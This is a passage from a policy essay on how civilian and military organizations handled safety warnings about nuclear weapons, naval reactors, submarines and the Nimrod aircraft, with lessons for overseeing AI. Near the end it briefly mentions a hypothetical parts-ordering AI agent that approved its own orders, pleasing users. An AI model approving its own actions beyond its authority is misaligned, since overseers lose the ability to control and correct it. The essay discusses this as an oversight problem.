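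The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers gave a concentrated effort better than even odds of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. They objected mainly to having it, because they saw little use for so large a bomb except to destroy cities. Fermi and Rabi, in a separate opinion, called it an evil thing in any light. Three of the five commissioners also opposed a crash program. On January 31, 1950, Truman overruled them and ordered work to go ahead.

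In this case, civilian control served the losing side about as well as it can. The advisers had an official way to object, and Truman heard their case against the bomb, along with the views of the Pentagon and Congress, before he decided. Feaver would say that Truman had the right to make that decision even if it was wrong. The advisers had also gone beyond the technical advice that the act created their committee to give, because whether the United States should own a weapon is the kind of question that elected leaders are supposed to answer.

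### Oppenheimer's clearance

By late 1953 Oppenheimer had left the advisory committee and was only an occasional consultant, but he still had a security clearance. That December the AEC suspended it and sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his links with Communists before and during the war, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and discouraged others from working on it. The letter came from Kenneth Nichols, who had urged Groves in 1945 to send the scientists' papers on to the president. Nichols had since retired from the Army and become the AEC's general manager.

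A panel of three civilians heard the case in April and May 1954. They found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one in June, a day before his consulting contract would have run out. Their majority cited his character and associations and denied that his advice on the bomb had counted against him. The concern about his character had some basis, since he had admitted lying to Army security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. But Groves had known much of this record and had cleared him in 1943. A cleared scientist who read the charges could easily conclude that unwelcome advice might be used against him years later. In 2022 the Energy Secretary voided the decision, citing a flawed process.

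The commission could do this without an order from any officer because it controlled access to restricted data. Anyone who lost access could no longer read the reports needed to make an informed objection. Technical dissenters are more vulnerable to this punishment than most people. An engineer who loses her job can still criticize a program, but if she also loses her clearance, her knowledge of it quickly goes out of date.

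### One agency to promote and to police

The 1946 act created a different problem by requiring the AEC both to encourage the development of atomic energy and to license its users and set safety standards. This hardly mattered while the government owned every reactor. Then *Public Law 703* (U.S. Congress, 1954) opened nuclear power to private companies, and the AEC had to decide whether to permit plants it was also encouraging them to build.

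In 1956 a company asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be confident it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC at first kept the report private and issued a construction permit, reasoning that the company could settle the open questions before it applied for an operating license. The Supreme Court later upheld the permit. In 1966 part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The AEC's approach was defensible, but an owner has already spent the money to build a reactor by the time it needs an operating license, and a regulator who also wants the industry to succeed will find it hard to refuse.

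Critics of the arrangement eventually prevailed, and Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Congress gave reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the laboratories and weapons to the Energy Research and Development Administration. The new regulator had no authority over weapon design, so safety review of weapons remained with the people who built them and the people who used them.

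### What a fire might do to a bomb

In the year Congress split the AEC, a group of engineers at Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico, tried to warn their superiors about that kind of risk. Sandia designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the electrical systems that arm and fire them. Its staff were civilians who worked for a contractor.

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) is the fullest account of what followed. "S2C" stands for safety, security and control. William Stevens ran Sandia's nuclear safety department and sided firmly with the engineers, so his judgments of their opponents need some caution. He admits that the events allow more than one interpretation. The National Security Archive, which obtained the report, notes that the journalist Eric Schlosser called it the best history of nuclear weapons safety.

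Engineers had designed the older bombs to be safe in storage and normal handling, but they had thought less about burning aircraft. Fiberglass circuit boards normally insulate, but they can conduct electricity once charred. Solder can melt out of a fuse, as intended, and then flow back and close the circuit again. Nobody could be sure where the current in a burning bomb would go, and it might reach the detonators.

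From 1968, the Pentagon's standard for new warheads allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident. Tests alone could never prove that a bomb met this standard. If testers burned *n* bombs and none detonated, they could be 95% confident only that the chance of a detonation in a fire was below about 3/*n*. They would have to burn about three million bombs, with no detonations, to show that the chance was below one in a million.

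Sandia therefore looked for a design whose safety did not depend on predicting how a charred circuit board would behave. It put a barrier around the parts that could set off the detonators. The only way through was a "strong link", a switch that closed only when it received a signal too complicated for a fire or lightning to produce by chance. Inside the barrier was a "weak link", a vital part that would fail at a lower temperature than the strong link, so a fire would disable the bomb before it could break down the protection.

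### Sixteen years of briefings

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the older bombs on aircraft were a serious risk and needed the new safety system. Glenn Fowler, the vice president above him, agreed.

Their first opponents were other civilians at Sandia. When the laboratory's top managers heard the proposal on February 1, 1974, their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, objected that a refit would imply Sandia had made mistakes, an argument for protecting the laboratory's reputation. They also argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, which was reasonable if the replacements came soon, and that the money was better spent on research.

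In April, Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves, the officer in charge of military applications at the AEC. Graves took no action, so on November 15, 1974, Fowler put the warning in a letter. He recommended that over the next ten years the government retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four others. Until then, he wanted the Secretary of Defense to be told of the danger and the older weapons to be kept on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

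Graves then visited Sandia with Don Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who had become the Pentagon's senior civilian for atomic weapons. The engineers showed them parts that had been through fires and crashes. Stevens reports that both men got very angry. Their departments responded to the warning by asking for detailed studies of each weapon, which Stevens considered mostly a way to delay.

Some of the studies were still very good. The services and laboratories staffed a joint review in 1975 and 1976 with people chosen for technical competence, and Stevens praised the results highly. But the findings led to little action. In 1977 Cotter, who wanted a smaller office, cut its nuclear safety staff from three officers to one and lowered the rank of the remaining post. Sandia's engineers kept giving their briefing, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard it.

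The armed services had reasons to go slowly. No accident had ever produced a nuclear explosion. Refitting a bomb cost money and took it out of service, and Cold War planners wanted bombers that could take off within minutes of a Soviet attack. New bombs were also getting the safer design, so each year the services had a reason to wait a little longer. After sixteen years, some of the oldest designs were still on alert.

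### The missile on the bombers

By the late 1980s the dispute centered on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying these missiles and other nuclear weapons had caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and a strong wind had blown the flames away from the weapons.

In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of defense programs at the Energy Department. He invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Energy and Defense Departments, to hear about the danger. He got no reply. In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the Under Secretary of Energy, who said the Secretaries of Energy and Defense should both have heard about it and named Wade as the person to handle it. For the rest of the year, Wade and his Pentagon counterpart, Robert Barker, exchanged letters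 that Stevens calls evasive.

That summer a review panel under Gordon Moe, a contractor and former Sandia engineer, reported to the Energy Department that "attention to safety has waned". In one of his last acts as president, Welber signed another letter of concern. The draft was addressed to the Under Secretary, but Welber softened it and sent it to Wade instead, to stay on good terms with the office above him. Like the earlier letter, it received no reply.

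Then the engineers had some luck. On April 26, 1989, John Glenn, an Ohio senator, was in New Mexico to campaign for a fellow senator, and the two spent half a day at Sandia. Peurifoy's briefing interested Glenn, who asked whether James Watkins, the new Energy Secretary, had heard it. Glenn was about to visit a plant with Watkins and offered to raise it with him. Moe was soon briefing Watkins and Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense. He insisted that Peurifoy attend, but Peurifoy's boss would not approve the trip. Narath, who had succeeded Welber as president, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting but eventually let him make the trip.

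Even then, the missile stayed on alert for another year. Barker ordered a new study and required it to calculate the risk as a probability, although the Energy Department had long maintained that nobody could calculate how damaged hardware would behave. The department's representative on a joint safety group had already written a minority opinion that the weapon failed the safety standards. When Sandia's staff tried to include the problem in the annual nuclear safety report to the president, officers working for Barker and Wade resisted.

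In May 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that the missile should come off alert. The Roanoke Times (1990), carrying a Washington Post story, reported that the recommendation was unanimous and seemed to surprise both departments. The Post then revealed that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. In June Cheney had it taken off the alert bombers while a study that Barker had designed continued. The study found in July that the missile's safety was inadequate, and Cheney made his order permanent in December.

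### Who knew and who could act

The engineers had the essential information by the end of 1973, but they could not alter a weapon in military hands. The Energy Department could build safer parts but could not make the Air Force install them. The Secretary of Defense could take a missile off alert with a single order, but in early 1988 he had apparently not been briefed, even though many of the 5,000 people who heard about the problem could have told him.

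The people who blocked the warning were mostly civilians. Cook and Narath were laboratory executives, Cotter was a former Sandia engineer, and Wade and Barker were civilians who had once worked together on nuclear testing. But Graves was a general, and officers resisted the wording of the annual report. Watkins, who was on the other side, was a retired admiral. The opponents all had a program to protect or a superior who would not welcome the news, while Glenn had neither.

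Accounts differ on what finally moved Cheney. Stevens gives more credit to persistence, luck and a leak to the press than to the directors' testimony. Cheney's order came within weeks of that testimony, but Stevens calls the idea that it moved him "nonsensical" and says the question caught the directors unprepared. Nukewatch (2019), an advocacy group, also lists "one journalist's expose" among the things that were needed. The end of the Cold War must have helped as well. The technical argument had not changed much, but after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, taking some missiles off alert no longer looked so dangerous.

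Taking part in this hurt some people's careers. Moe's firm did much of its business with the military, and Stevens believed Moe's zeal displeased its customers. Moe left for a master's degree in artificial intelligence and rejoined the firm a few years later.

### What the Drell panel recommended

In June 1990 Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to review nuclear weapons safety. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), praised the services' care and professionalism in handling the weapons. But the panel was troubled that serious problems "known for at least a decade" had gone unattended. One reason was that building new weapons had taken priority over improving old ones.

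Drell's panel wanted modern electrical safety systems in every weapon, and explosives that resist fire and impact in every bomb and missile carried by aircraft. It also proposed "red teams" to challenge each design. They would normally work with the designers but could take unresolved disputes to the two secretaries. The panel also wanted an Energy Department official to chair the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Pentagon held two of the three seats, on questions of safety.

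The panel also considered the rule that only a serving general or admiral could run military applications at the Energy Department. Congress had created a version of this rule in 1946, and Graves held the post that received the first warning because of the rule. The panel recommended choosing the best-qualified person, "civilian or military".

By 1995, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the panel's concerns were mostly resolved. Retiring old weapons, which the end of the Cold War made much easier, resolved many of them. The new arrangements for hearing warnings were less successful. A safety committee under the Nuclear Weapons Council had begun work in 1989, but the Pentagon could outvote the Energy Department on it by five to one, and over time the departments sent increasingly junior people. In January 1994 Richard Hahn, an original member of the committee,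 wrote a memo objecting to a plan to merge it with another committee. The council merged them that summer.

### A letter that nobody may edit

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. Three years later President Clinton asked for a yearly judgment on whether the weapons were still safe and reliable without tests, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2002. The law requires this judgment from the heads of the three laboratories and the commander of Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for using the weapons.

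PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress Regarding the Condition* reproduces the current text of the reporting requirement. By December 1, the laboratory heads must report to the Secretary of Energy, and the commander to the Secretary of Defense, on the weapon types for which each is responsible. By February 1, the two secretaries must send the president "each report, without change", along with any comments. The president must forward everything to Congress by March 15. If the president does not, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees by March 30.

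The law's requirement that the secretaries pass on the laboratory heads' letters "without change" would have settled the argument over the 1989 safety report. If Sandia's president had written that the SRAM-A was unsafe, Barker's and Wade's staffs could have added a page disagreeing with him but could not have removed what he wrote. The law also requires each laboratory head to mention anything that makes it harder to judge the weapons accurately. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence* confirms that the secretaries pass the letters on unaltered.

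However, the protection begins only when the head of a laboratory signs a letter. In 1974 Sandia's own managers turned Peurifoy down. In 1989 Welber softened his own letter though no one above him had asked him to, and under the law the president would have received that softened version.

The red teams in the current law are also weaker than the ones Drell's panel proposed. Each must include experts from the other two laboratories, which is a check because those experts know the subject and work for rivals. But the team reports to the head of the laboratory it is reviewing, who must summarize and discuss its findings in the annual report but can choose how much to emphasize them. The law does not give the team a way to report directly to either secretary.

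The reports go to the president and Congress only in classified form, so a reporter could not lawfully do what the Post did in 1990. Keeping a weapon's faults secret from an enemy makes sense, but it removes one of the pressures that worked last time. No one is required to act on the reports, either. Laboratory heads are also judging weapons that bring in their laboratories' money. Nukewatch quotes Peurifoy complaining in retirement that the program's managers seemed to think their job was to "increase the weapon program budget and protect payroll". It is hard to say which way this biases the heads' judgment, because a worrying letter might attract money for repairs, while a reassuring one might protect a design the laboratory is proud of.

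### Should the Pentagon own the laboratories?

When Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, it ordered a study of whether the weapons work should move to the Pentagon. Stevens helped write a paper for that study, and he reports that safety and control of the weapons became the pivotal issue. The paper introduced the phrase "dual-agency judgment and responsibilities", meaning that a civilian department and the military should each be satisfied that a weapon is safe. The study's final report relied on this argument, and the laboratories stayed under civilian control.

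A dispute from those same years shows what a second judgment can add. Colonel Marvin Sullivan, of the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, wanted to put more weapons on each transport aircraft. This would mean fewer flights and so fewer crashes, and he estimated it would save about $18 million a year. Experts from the laboratories objected that each crash could then spread much more plutonium. Both were right. Suppose the military doubles the load and halves the number of flights. The chance of a crash falls by half and the plutonium aboard doubles, so the average amount at risk each year is unchanged, but the worst accident is twice as bad. The choice depends on how much weight to give a rare disaster. The Pentagon reportedly shelved the proposal, and the civilian agency stopped its own flights of such weapons.

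The best case for civilian ownership is that it gives the engineers their own cabinet secretary. Watkins could take the SRAM-A problem to Cheney as an equal. If the Pentagon had owned Sandia, Peurifoy's complaint would probably have gone up through Barker, who opposed it, and no other cabinet secretary would have been there to bring it to Cheney. Civilian laboratories have also sometimes reported their own problems. In June 1975, officials at Los Alamos and Livermore jointly told the government that new calculations had revealed a possible danger in how weapons were stored, and their warning led to a two-year study.

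The argument for moving the laboratories is partly about money. The Pentagon decides what warheads it wants, but the Energy Department pays for most of the work, so a general can ask for a more elaborate warhead without giving up an aircraft to get it. If the Pentagon had to pay, it might ask for less. Moving the laboratories would also make it clearer whom to blame. Wade and Barker exchanged letters for most of 1988 while the missile stayed on the bombers. If a single department had held the same information, it alone would have been responsible for the delay.

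The proposal has been raised repeatedly. In 2009 the White House budget office asked for another study of moving the weapons agency, and a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress advised against the move the same year. It would make one official responsible for both the bombers and the engineers who worry about their safety. Such an official could have made a decision on the SRAM-A in 1974 but, given how Cotter and Graves reacted to the burned circuit boards, might well have left the missile on alert.

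## Can uniformed organizations run dangerous technology safely?

Officers have some advantages in running a dangerous machine. They command the people it might kill, and many have operated something similar with a tired crew in bad weather. An evaluator worried about how the machine handles snow might do well under a boss who has driven a truck in it. Officers also train to follow written procedures when nobody is watching, and they stay in the profession for decades, while a political appointee may leave within two years.

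These advantages have limits. An officer usually changes posts every two or three years, so a career civil servant may have worked on a program for longer. Commanders are responsible for the mission as well as for lives, and the two can conflict. The safety record is mixed. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which began in 1948, has never had a reactor accident, but a British aircraft burned in 2006 after a team led by an officer had accepted a written assessment that it was safe.

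### One admiral with two employers

Naval Reactors designs and oversees the nuclear engines of American submarines and aircraft carriers. By April 2026 its ships had steamed more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). NASA (2003) studied the program for lessons for human spaceflight and reported that the program had never had a reactor accident. Naval Reactors staff helped verify NASA's account, and most of the program's technical requirements are secret, so outsiders can't check all of this for themselves.

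Hyman Rickover, a Navy officer, founded the Navy's nuclear propulsion program and ran it for 34 years while holding jobs in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan issued an executive order to preserve the arrangement. Congress has since put the order into law, and the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps it in force until another law changes it, so a president cannot rewrite it alone.

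Under the order, one director heads both the Navy's part of the program and the Energy Department's. The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion, but may be a civilian or a Navy officer, active or retired. Every director so far has been an admiral, so nobody knows how a civilian would do. Choosing an officer can also delay the appointment. William Houston, the current director, waited about six months for confirmation while a senator blocked all military promotions over an unrelated policy, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*.

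The director of Naval Reactors serves an eight-year term, which the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy can end early only if both agree. A Navy Secretary frustrated that a reactor problem is keeping submarines in port therefore can't remove the director alone. The director also has direct access to both secretaries. Some directors still leave early, as Admiral John Richardson did in 2015, when he became Chief of Naval Operations after less than three years in the post.

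The director has a say in choosing, training and assigning the people who operate and maintain the reactors. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told senators that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates and that the program trains every nuclear operator in the fleet. Most technical staff at headquarters begin as naval officers. After five years, as NASA described it, the best can stay in uniform or become civil servants in the same organization. Since an engineer can become a civilian and keep working for the same admiral, the program's leaders evidently do not think the change in status matters much to her judgment.

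In 2003 about 40 people reported directly to the director, including the heads of field offices, who wrote to him every two weeks and spoke to him privately. Captains of nuclear ships wrote to him every quarter. The program manager and every relevant technical manager had to agree on important decisions, and if nobody disagreed, managers were supposed to find the opposing argument. The main contractors got a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they could report a problem late in the job without losing one.

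At Naval Reactors, the same director develops the reactors, sets their safety standards and enforces them. NASA found that the program considered a separate safety office unnecessary. The Atomic Energy Commission combined similar roles, and Congress eventually broke it up. Combining them may work better at Naval Reactors because the director understands the engineering and stays long enough to deal with the results. The director also doesn't have to deliver the submarine. A program manager outside Naval Reactors does that, and Naval Reactors has the power to refuse what that manager wants.

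Military staffing did not prevent a fatal accident at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho. In January 1961, three servicemen died there when one of them lifted a control rod too far by hand during maintenance. Because of the reactor's design, lifting a single rod could start a runaway reaction. Naval Reactors now uses the accident in its training.

### Three signatures for a submarine

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint failed and the engine room flooded. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied its ballast tanks. The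 reactor itself hurt nobody, so Naval Reactors still has a record of no reactor accidents despite the 129 deaths.

The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. At its last shipyard visit, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on the condition that the testing not delay the ship. About 20 of those joints (14%) were substandard. If the untested joints were similar, more than 400 of the 3,000 were substandard. The Thresher went to sea despite these results, which were a warning much like the snow pictures.

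Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program whose only purpose is to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can resurface. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and reactors. SUBSAFE is not responsible for whether a submarine can carry out its mission, so its staff do not have to trade watertightness against anything else.

At headquarters, SUBSAFE divides the work among three offices. The program manager handles cost and schedule and must comply with the safety rules. The technical authority sets the standards and approves or rejects exceptions. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits the work. Before a submarine can go on sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with representatives of the other two offices in the room. Any of the three can stop certification until someone resolves the problem.

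The rule about evidence may matter as much as the vetoes. Workers sign records of welds, tests and installed parts, and the Navy keeps those records for the submarine's whole life. Sullivan testified that "without objective quality evidence there is no basis for certification," however well the work was done. If anyone later opens up a certified part, the paperwork must be done again. Applied to the vehicle detector, this rule would require the program manager to show that somebody had tested it in snow, rather than require the evaluator to prove the danger before anyone stopped.

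From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in 2003 it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause the program would not have prevented.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 more submarines in those forty years, but that comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect because many of the early submarines were primitive. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of the Thresher, the Navy lost only two others outside combat, the Cochino in 1949 and the Stickleback in 1958. At that rate of three losses in 18 years, it would still have lost six or seven in the next forty. Better ships and navigation probably explain some of the improvement, but a drop that large is good evidence that SUBSAFE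 helped.

However, it had nearly worn out by the mid-1980s, when reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and people had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had already made the safety office a separate organization in 1985, more than twenty years into the program. In 2003, Sullivan doubted that his command could keep giving submarine programs enough technical support. It had hired over 1,000 engineers since 1998, but had only 300 more than it did then.

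SUBSAFE is a mixed program in which admirals hold many of the top jobs and civil servants and contractors do much of the work. Its designers and senior managers, including civilians, routinely go on sea trials. Seventeen civilians died on the Thresher, so civilian engineers also have a personal reason to care about the quality of the welds.

### Fourteen people and a safety case

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft, and by 2006 the fleet was more than thirty years old. On September 2 that year, Nimrod XV230 refueled in the air over Afghanistan. Fuel leaked onto a pipe hot enough to ignite it. The fire started in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people aboard died.

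The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) traced the fire to design changes from the 1960s onward and to earlier leaks that people had come to accept as normal. The best chance to catch the danger came in 2004 and 2005, when the Nimrod team prepared a safety case, a document meant to explain why the risks were acceptable. The safety case left 40% of the risks improperly resolved, including the fatal one. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and few knew the document existed.

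*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) names three organizations involved in the safety case: the manufacturer BAE Systems, the ministry's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company acting as independent adviser. According to The Independent, the report accused BAE of "deliberately" keeping the scale of the hazard from its customer. The report also held the ministry substantially responsible.

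Officers held several of the most important posts. George Baber, an RAF group captain, led the project team, and an Army general and then an air chief marshal headed the defense logistics organization above it. Haddon-Cave criticized all three by name in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his review. In 1998 an RAF team had warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and too many demands. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment", even though the crews knew the operating conditions.

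The ministry then made matters worse by reorganizing. It set the logistics organization a goal of cutting costs by 20%, abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, and moved from specialist departments toward project teams. It also removed a layer of senior officers who had supervised airworthiness. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when that happened. A former senior officer recalled that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Haddon-Cave thought reform of defense buying was long overdue, but this reorganization shows how officers can drift toward cost targets when their superiors reward them for it.

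### A regulator with three stars

Haddon-Cave still recommended putting a three-star officer in charge of an independent regulator. In a December 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including this one. The Military Aviation Authority opened in April 2010 under an air marshal, who reported to the ministry's most senior civil servant. It could write airworthiness rules, audit the services and order immediate safety action. The services kept the offices that formally release aircraft for use.

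The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* reports that engineers in airworthiness posts could now contact the regulator directly, bypassing their chain of command, a further change that would have helped the Nimrod's maintainers. Each service also had to name "duty holders", people personally responsible for risks to life in their part of the organization. Haddon-Cave had asked the ministry to protect the regulator's money and posts from cuts, but the regulator had never had its full staff.

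Results since then have been modest. In its *Defence Air Safety Annual Report* for 2014-15, the Military Aviation Authority could give only "Limited Assurance" of air safety. The authority is now part of a wider Defence Safety Authority, which another air marshal leads. In August 2026, its *DSA Annual Assurance Report* rated the RAF's main command one grade higher for safety than the Army's and the Navy's. This is slightly encouraging for the air regulator, but the ministry's civilian-run science laboratory also got the higher grade, and its largely civilian equipment organization got the lower one. The grades therefore don't divide neatly between uniformed and civilian organizations, though the comparison is weak because the organizations do very different work.

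The report also criticized a tendency to treat governance activity as proof that somebody was controlling a risk, as the Nimrod team had done with its safety case. It called the shortage of qualified people the most serious obstacle to improvement.

### An admiral and a scientist in charge together

Some Navy laboratories split the top job between an officer and a civilian. A February 2003 chart that NASA reproduced shows an admiral commanding the Naval Surface Warfare Center, with a senior civil servant as technical director. The Naval Undersea Warfare Center had the same arrangement. The commander usually serves a few years and knows what the fleet needs, while the civilian usually stays longer and looks after the technical work.

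Joint leadership of this kind can leave civilian scientists a good deal of freedom. At China Lake, a Navy weapons station in California that was also run this way, William McLean's team began work on the Sidewinder missile in the late 1940s, before the Navy had formally asked for one. But this example doesn't show whether civilians at such a station could also stop a dangerous project.

The civilian's independence also depends on the commander's other duties. On the 2003 chart, the officer in charge of the undersea center also led the directorate that supported submarines already in service, so he was one of the center's main customers. If he wanted to suppress an unwelcome finding, the technical director would have needed someone else to report it to.

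### The scientist nobody audited

In Pakistan, more military control probably did reduce a danger. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a firm that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, and he took designs home. In 1976 Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave him his own laboratory at Kahuta. It was independent of the country's atomic energy commission, and Khan reported to the top of the government. He bought parts secretly abroad, and few officials could question his purchases or spending.

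The laboratory produced the enriched uranium Pakistan wanted. But from the late 1980s, Khan's purchasing network also supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It also gave Libya a bomb design.

Around 1999 Pakistan's military set up the Strategic Plans Division under a general. The division became the staff of a new National Command Authority of senior ministers and military chiefs, and it took over planning and security for the nuclear program. Khan lost control of his laboratory in 2001. In October 2003 Western officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched, and the following February Khan confessed on television. The division tightened the screening of staff and the oversight of laboratories, and no sales on that scale have come to light since.

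Crediting the army with rescuing the program from a civilian would be too generous, because generals ruled Pakistan for much of this period and soldiers guarded Kahuta. Khan later said that the army had known about a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea, but the government denied this. The clear change was that one organization could look into his laboratory's people, money and shipments, though a competent civilian agency might have done the same. The division also had to stop experts from giving technology away, which is a different job from hearing their warnings. A scientist who expects the security staff to watch her closely may be less inclined to report a problem.

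### Do disciplined organizations learn?

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied organizations that had surprisingly few accidents for the risks they ran, including air traffic control and the crews of Navy aircraft carriers. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan summarized its conditions for safety. Leaders must give safety a high priority, and people and equipment must have backups. Junior people must have authority to act, within a strong shared culture and with constant training. The organization must also learn from its errors and practice for the ones too serious to risk making.

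Landau and Chisholm (1995) describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on the deck of an aircraft carrier, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on shore until someone found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a commendation at a ceremony on deck. In this case military discipline encouraged honesty, because the whole crew saw the sailor commended for admitting a mistake.

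Sagan tested the theory on the American nuclear forces, which had plenty of discipline, money and backups, and found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their launch equipment so that they could have fired missiles without the usual outside check. Sagan reports that someone altered the evidence during the later investigation to keep higher authorities from finding out. He argued that the loyalty and secrecy of a military unit can lead its members to hide errors to protect its reputation, which prevents anyone from learning from them. Civilians showed a similar reluctance toward the Sandia engineers who spent sixteen years warning about older nuclear weapons, so the problem is not confined to soldiers.

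*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by Scott Sagan, argues that backups can make people less careful because they think someone else is checking. Suppose three reviewers each miss one fault in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss the same fault only once in a thousand. If two of them trust the first, the chance rises to one in ten. Three organizations worked on the Nimrod's safety case and still missed the fire hazard. SUBSAFE reduces this risk by giving its three offices different jobs and requiring one to present its evidence to the other two.

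La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had described what reliable organizations did and had never promised that copying them would prevent accidents. Both sides' evidence also has problems. The Berkeley researchers chose organizations that were already doing well, and the crews knew visitors were watching. Sagan's close calls ended without an accidental nuclear explosion, so a defender of the nuclear forces could say the backups had worked.

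A difference in how quickly mistakes become visible helps reconcile the two accounts. Hundreds of people can see a bad carrier landing within seconds. An officer who defeats a launch safeguard sees nothing happen, and may conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary. Many AI faults are similarly hard to notice. The parts-ordering agent that approved its own orders made its users happy, and a unit that valued loyalty could easily have left it running.

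### What an AI program could copy

Officers and civilians worked together in the Navy's successful submarine programs, so the programs' safety probably did not come from uniformed authority. Their experts stayed for years and led the organizations that set the rules. People who were not responsible for delivering a submarine could refuse to let it sail. When evidence of safety was missing, the decision went against the program manager. Training regularly reminded staff of accidents that most of them had not seen. A defense agency could adopt these practices for AI whether an officer or a civilian led it.

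The engineering standards are much harder to copy. An inspector can compare a pipe joint with a written requirement, and a joint that passes will behave much like others of its kind. By 2003, Naval Reactors' specifications drew on 5,400 reactor-years of operation across 27 plant designs. AI companies replace their models often, and experience with one model is an uncertain guide to the next. Testers can measure how often a model errs on a set of images, but nobody has a standard for deciding which images make a test sufficient.

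Britain's military air regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (2025), wrote in a notice on AI in aircraft systems that it was "not currently possible to be prescriptive" about resolving AI's safety issues without "architectural mitigation", meaning safeguards in the design of the surrounding system. It still allowed AI, provided that the safety case covered the risks and the uncertainty in any figures for them. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also wants evidence that an AI system works within a declared set of operating conditions, along with controls on the quality of its data. A developer who had tested a system only in deserts could therefore declare only desert conditions.

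SUBSAFE's methods probably fit best with the safeguards around a model. The Navy certifies particular structures and systems, and does not try to predict everything a crew might do. An agency could likewise certify that the parts-ordering agent cannot reach a password or approve an order. Engineers can test those limits, record the results and test again whenever someone changes the software. This would work less well for the vehicle detector, because the danger is that the model will misjudge a picture, and restricting its access would not prevent it from labeling a school bus as a missile launcher.

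## Does the reporting line decide whether a warning is heard?

A separate reporting line can get a warning past a manager with a deadline, but it cannot make the person who receives it act. NASA lost two space shuttles after managers overrode or turned away worried engineers. In the 2008 financial crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better than banks where that officer reported to the chief executive, though the best-known comparison rests on only thirteen such banks. The Pentagon's operational test office has a very independent reporting line, but a civilian secretary cut more than half of its staff in 2025.

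### How a warning gets lost

The evaluator with the snow pictures may never mention the school buses, because the deadline is Friday and her boss is already in a bad mood. If she does, her team leader may write "somewhat reduced performance in winter conditions", which is accurate but too mild to alarm anyone. The program manager may understand the warning and reject it because fixing the problem would make him late. The warning may also reach a safety adviser who believes it but has no power to delay anything. The Sandia engineers' briefing on older nuclear weapons reached about 5,000 people, most of whom had no authority to remove a missile from a bomber.

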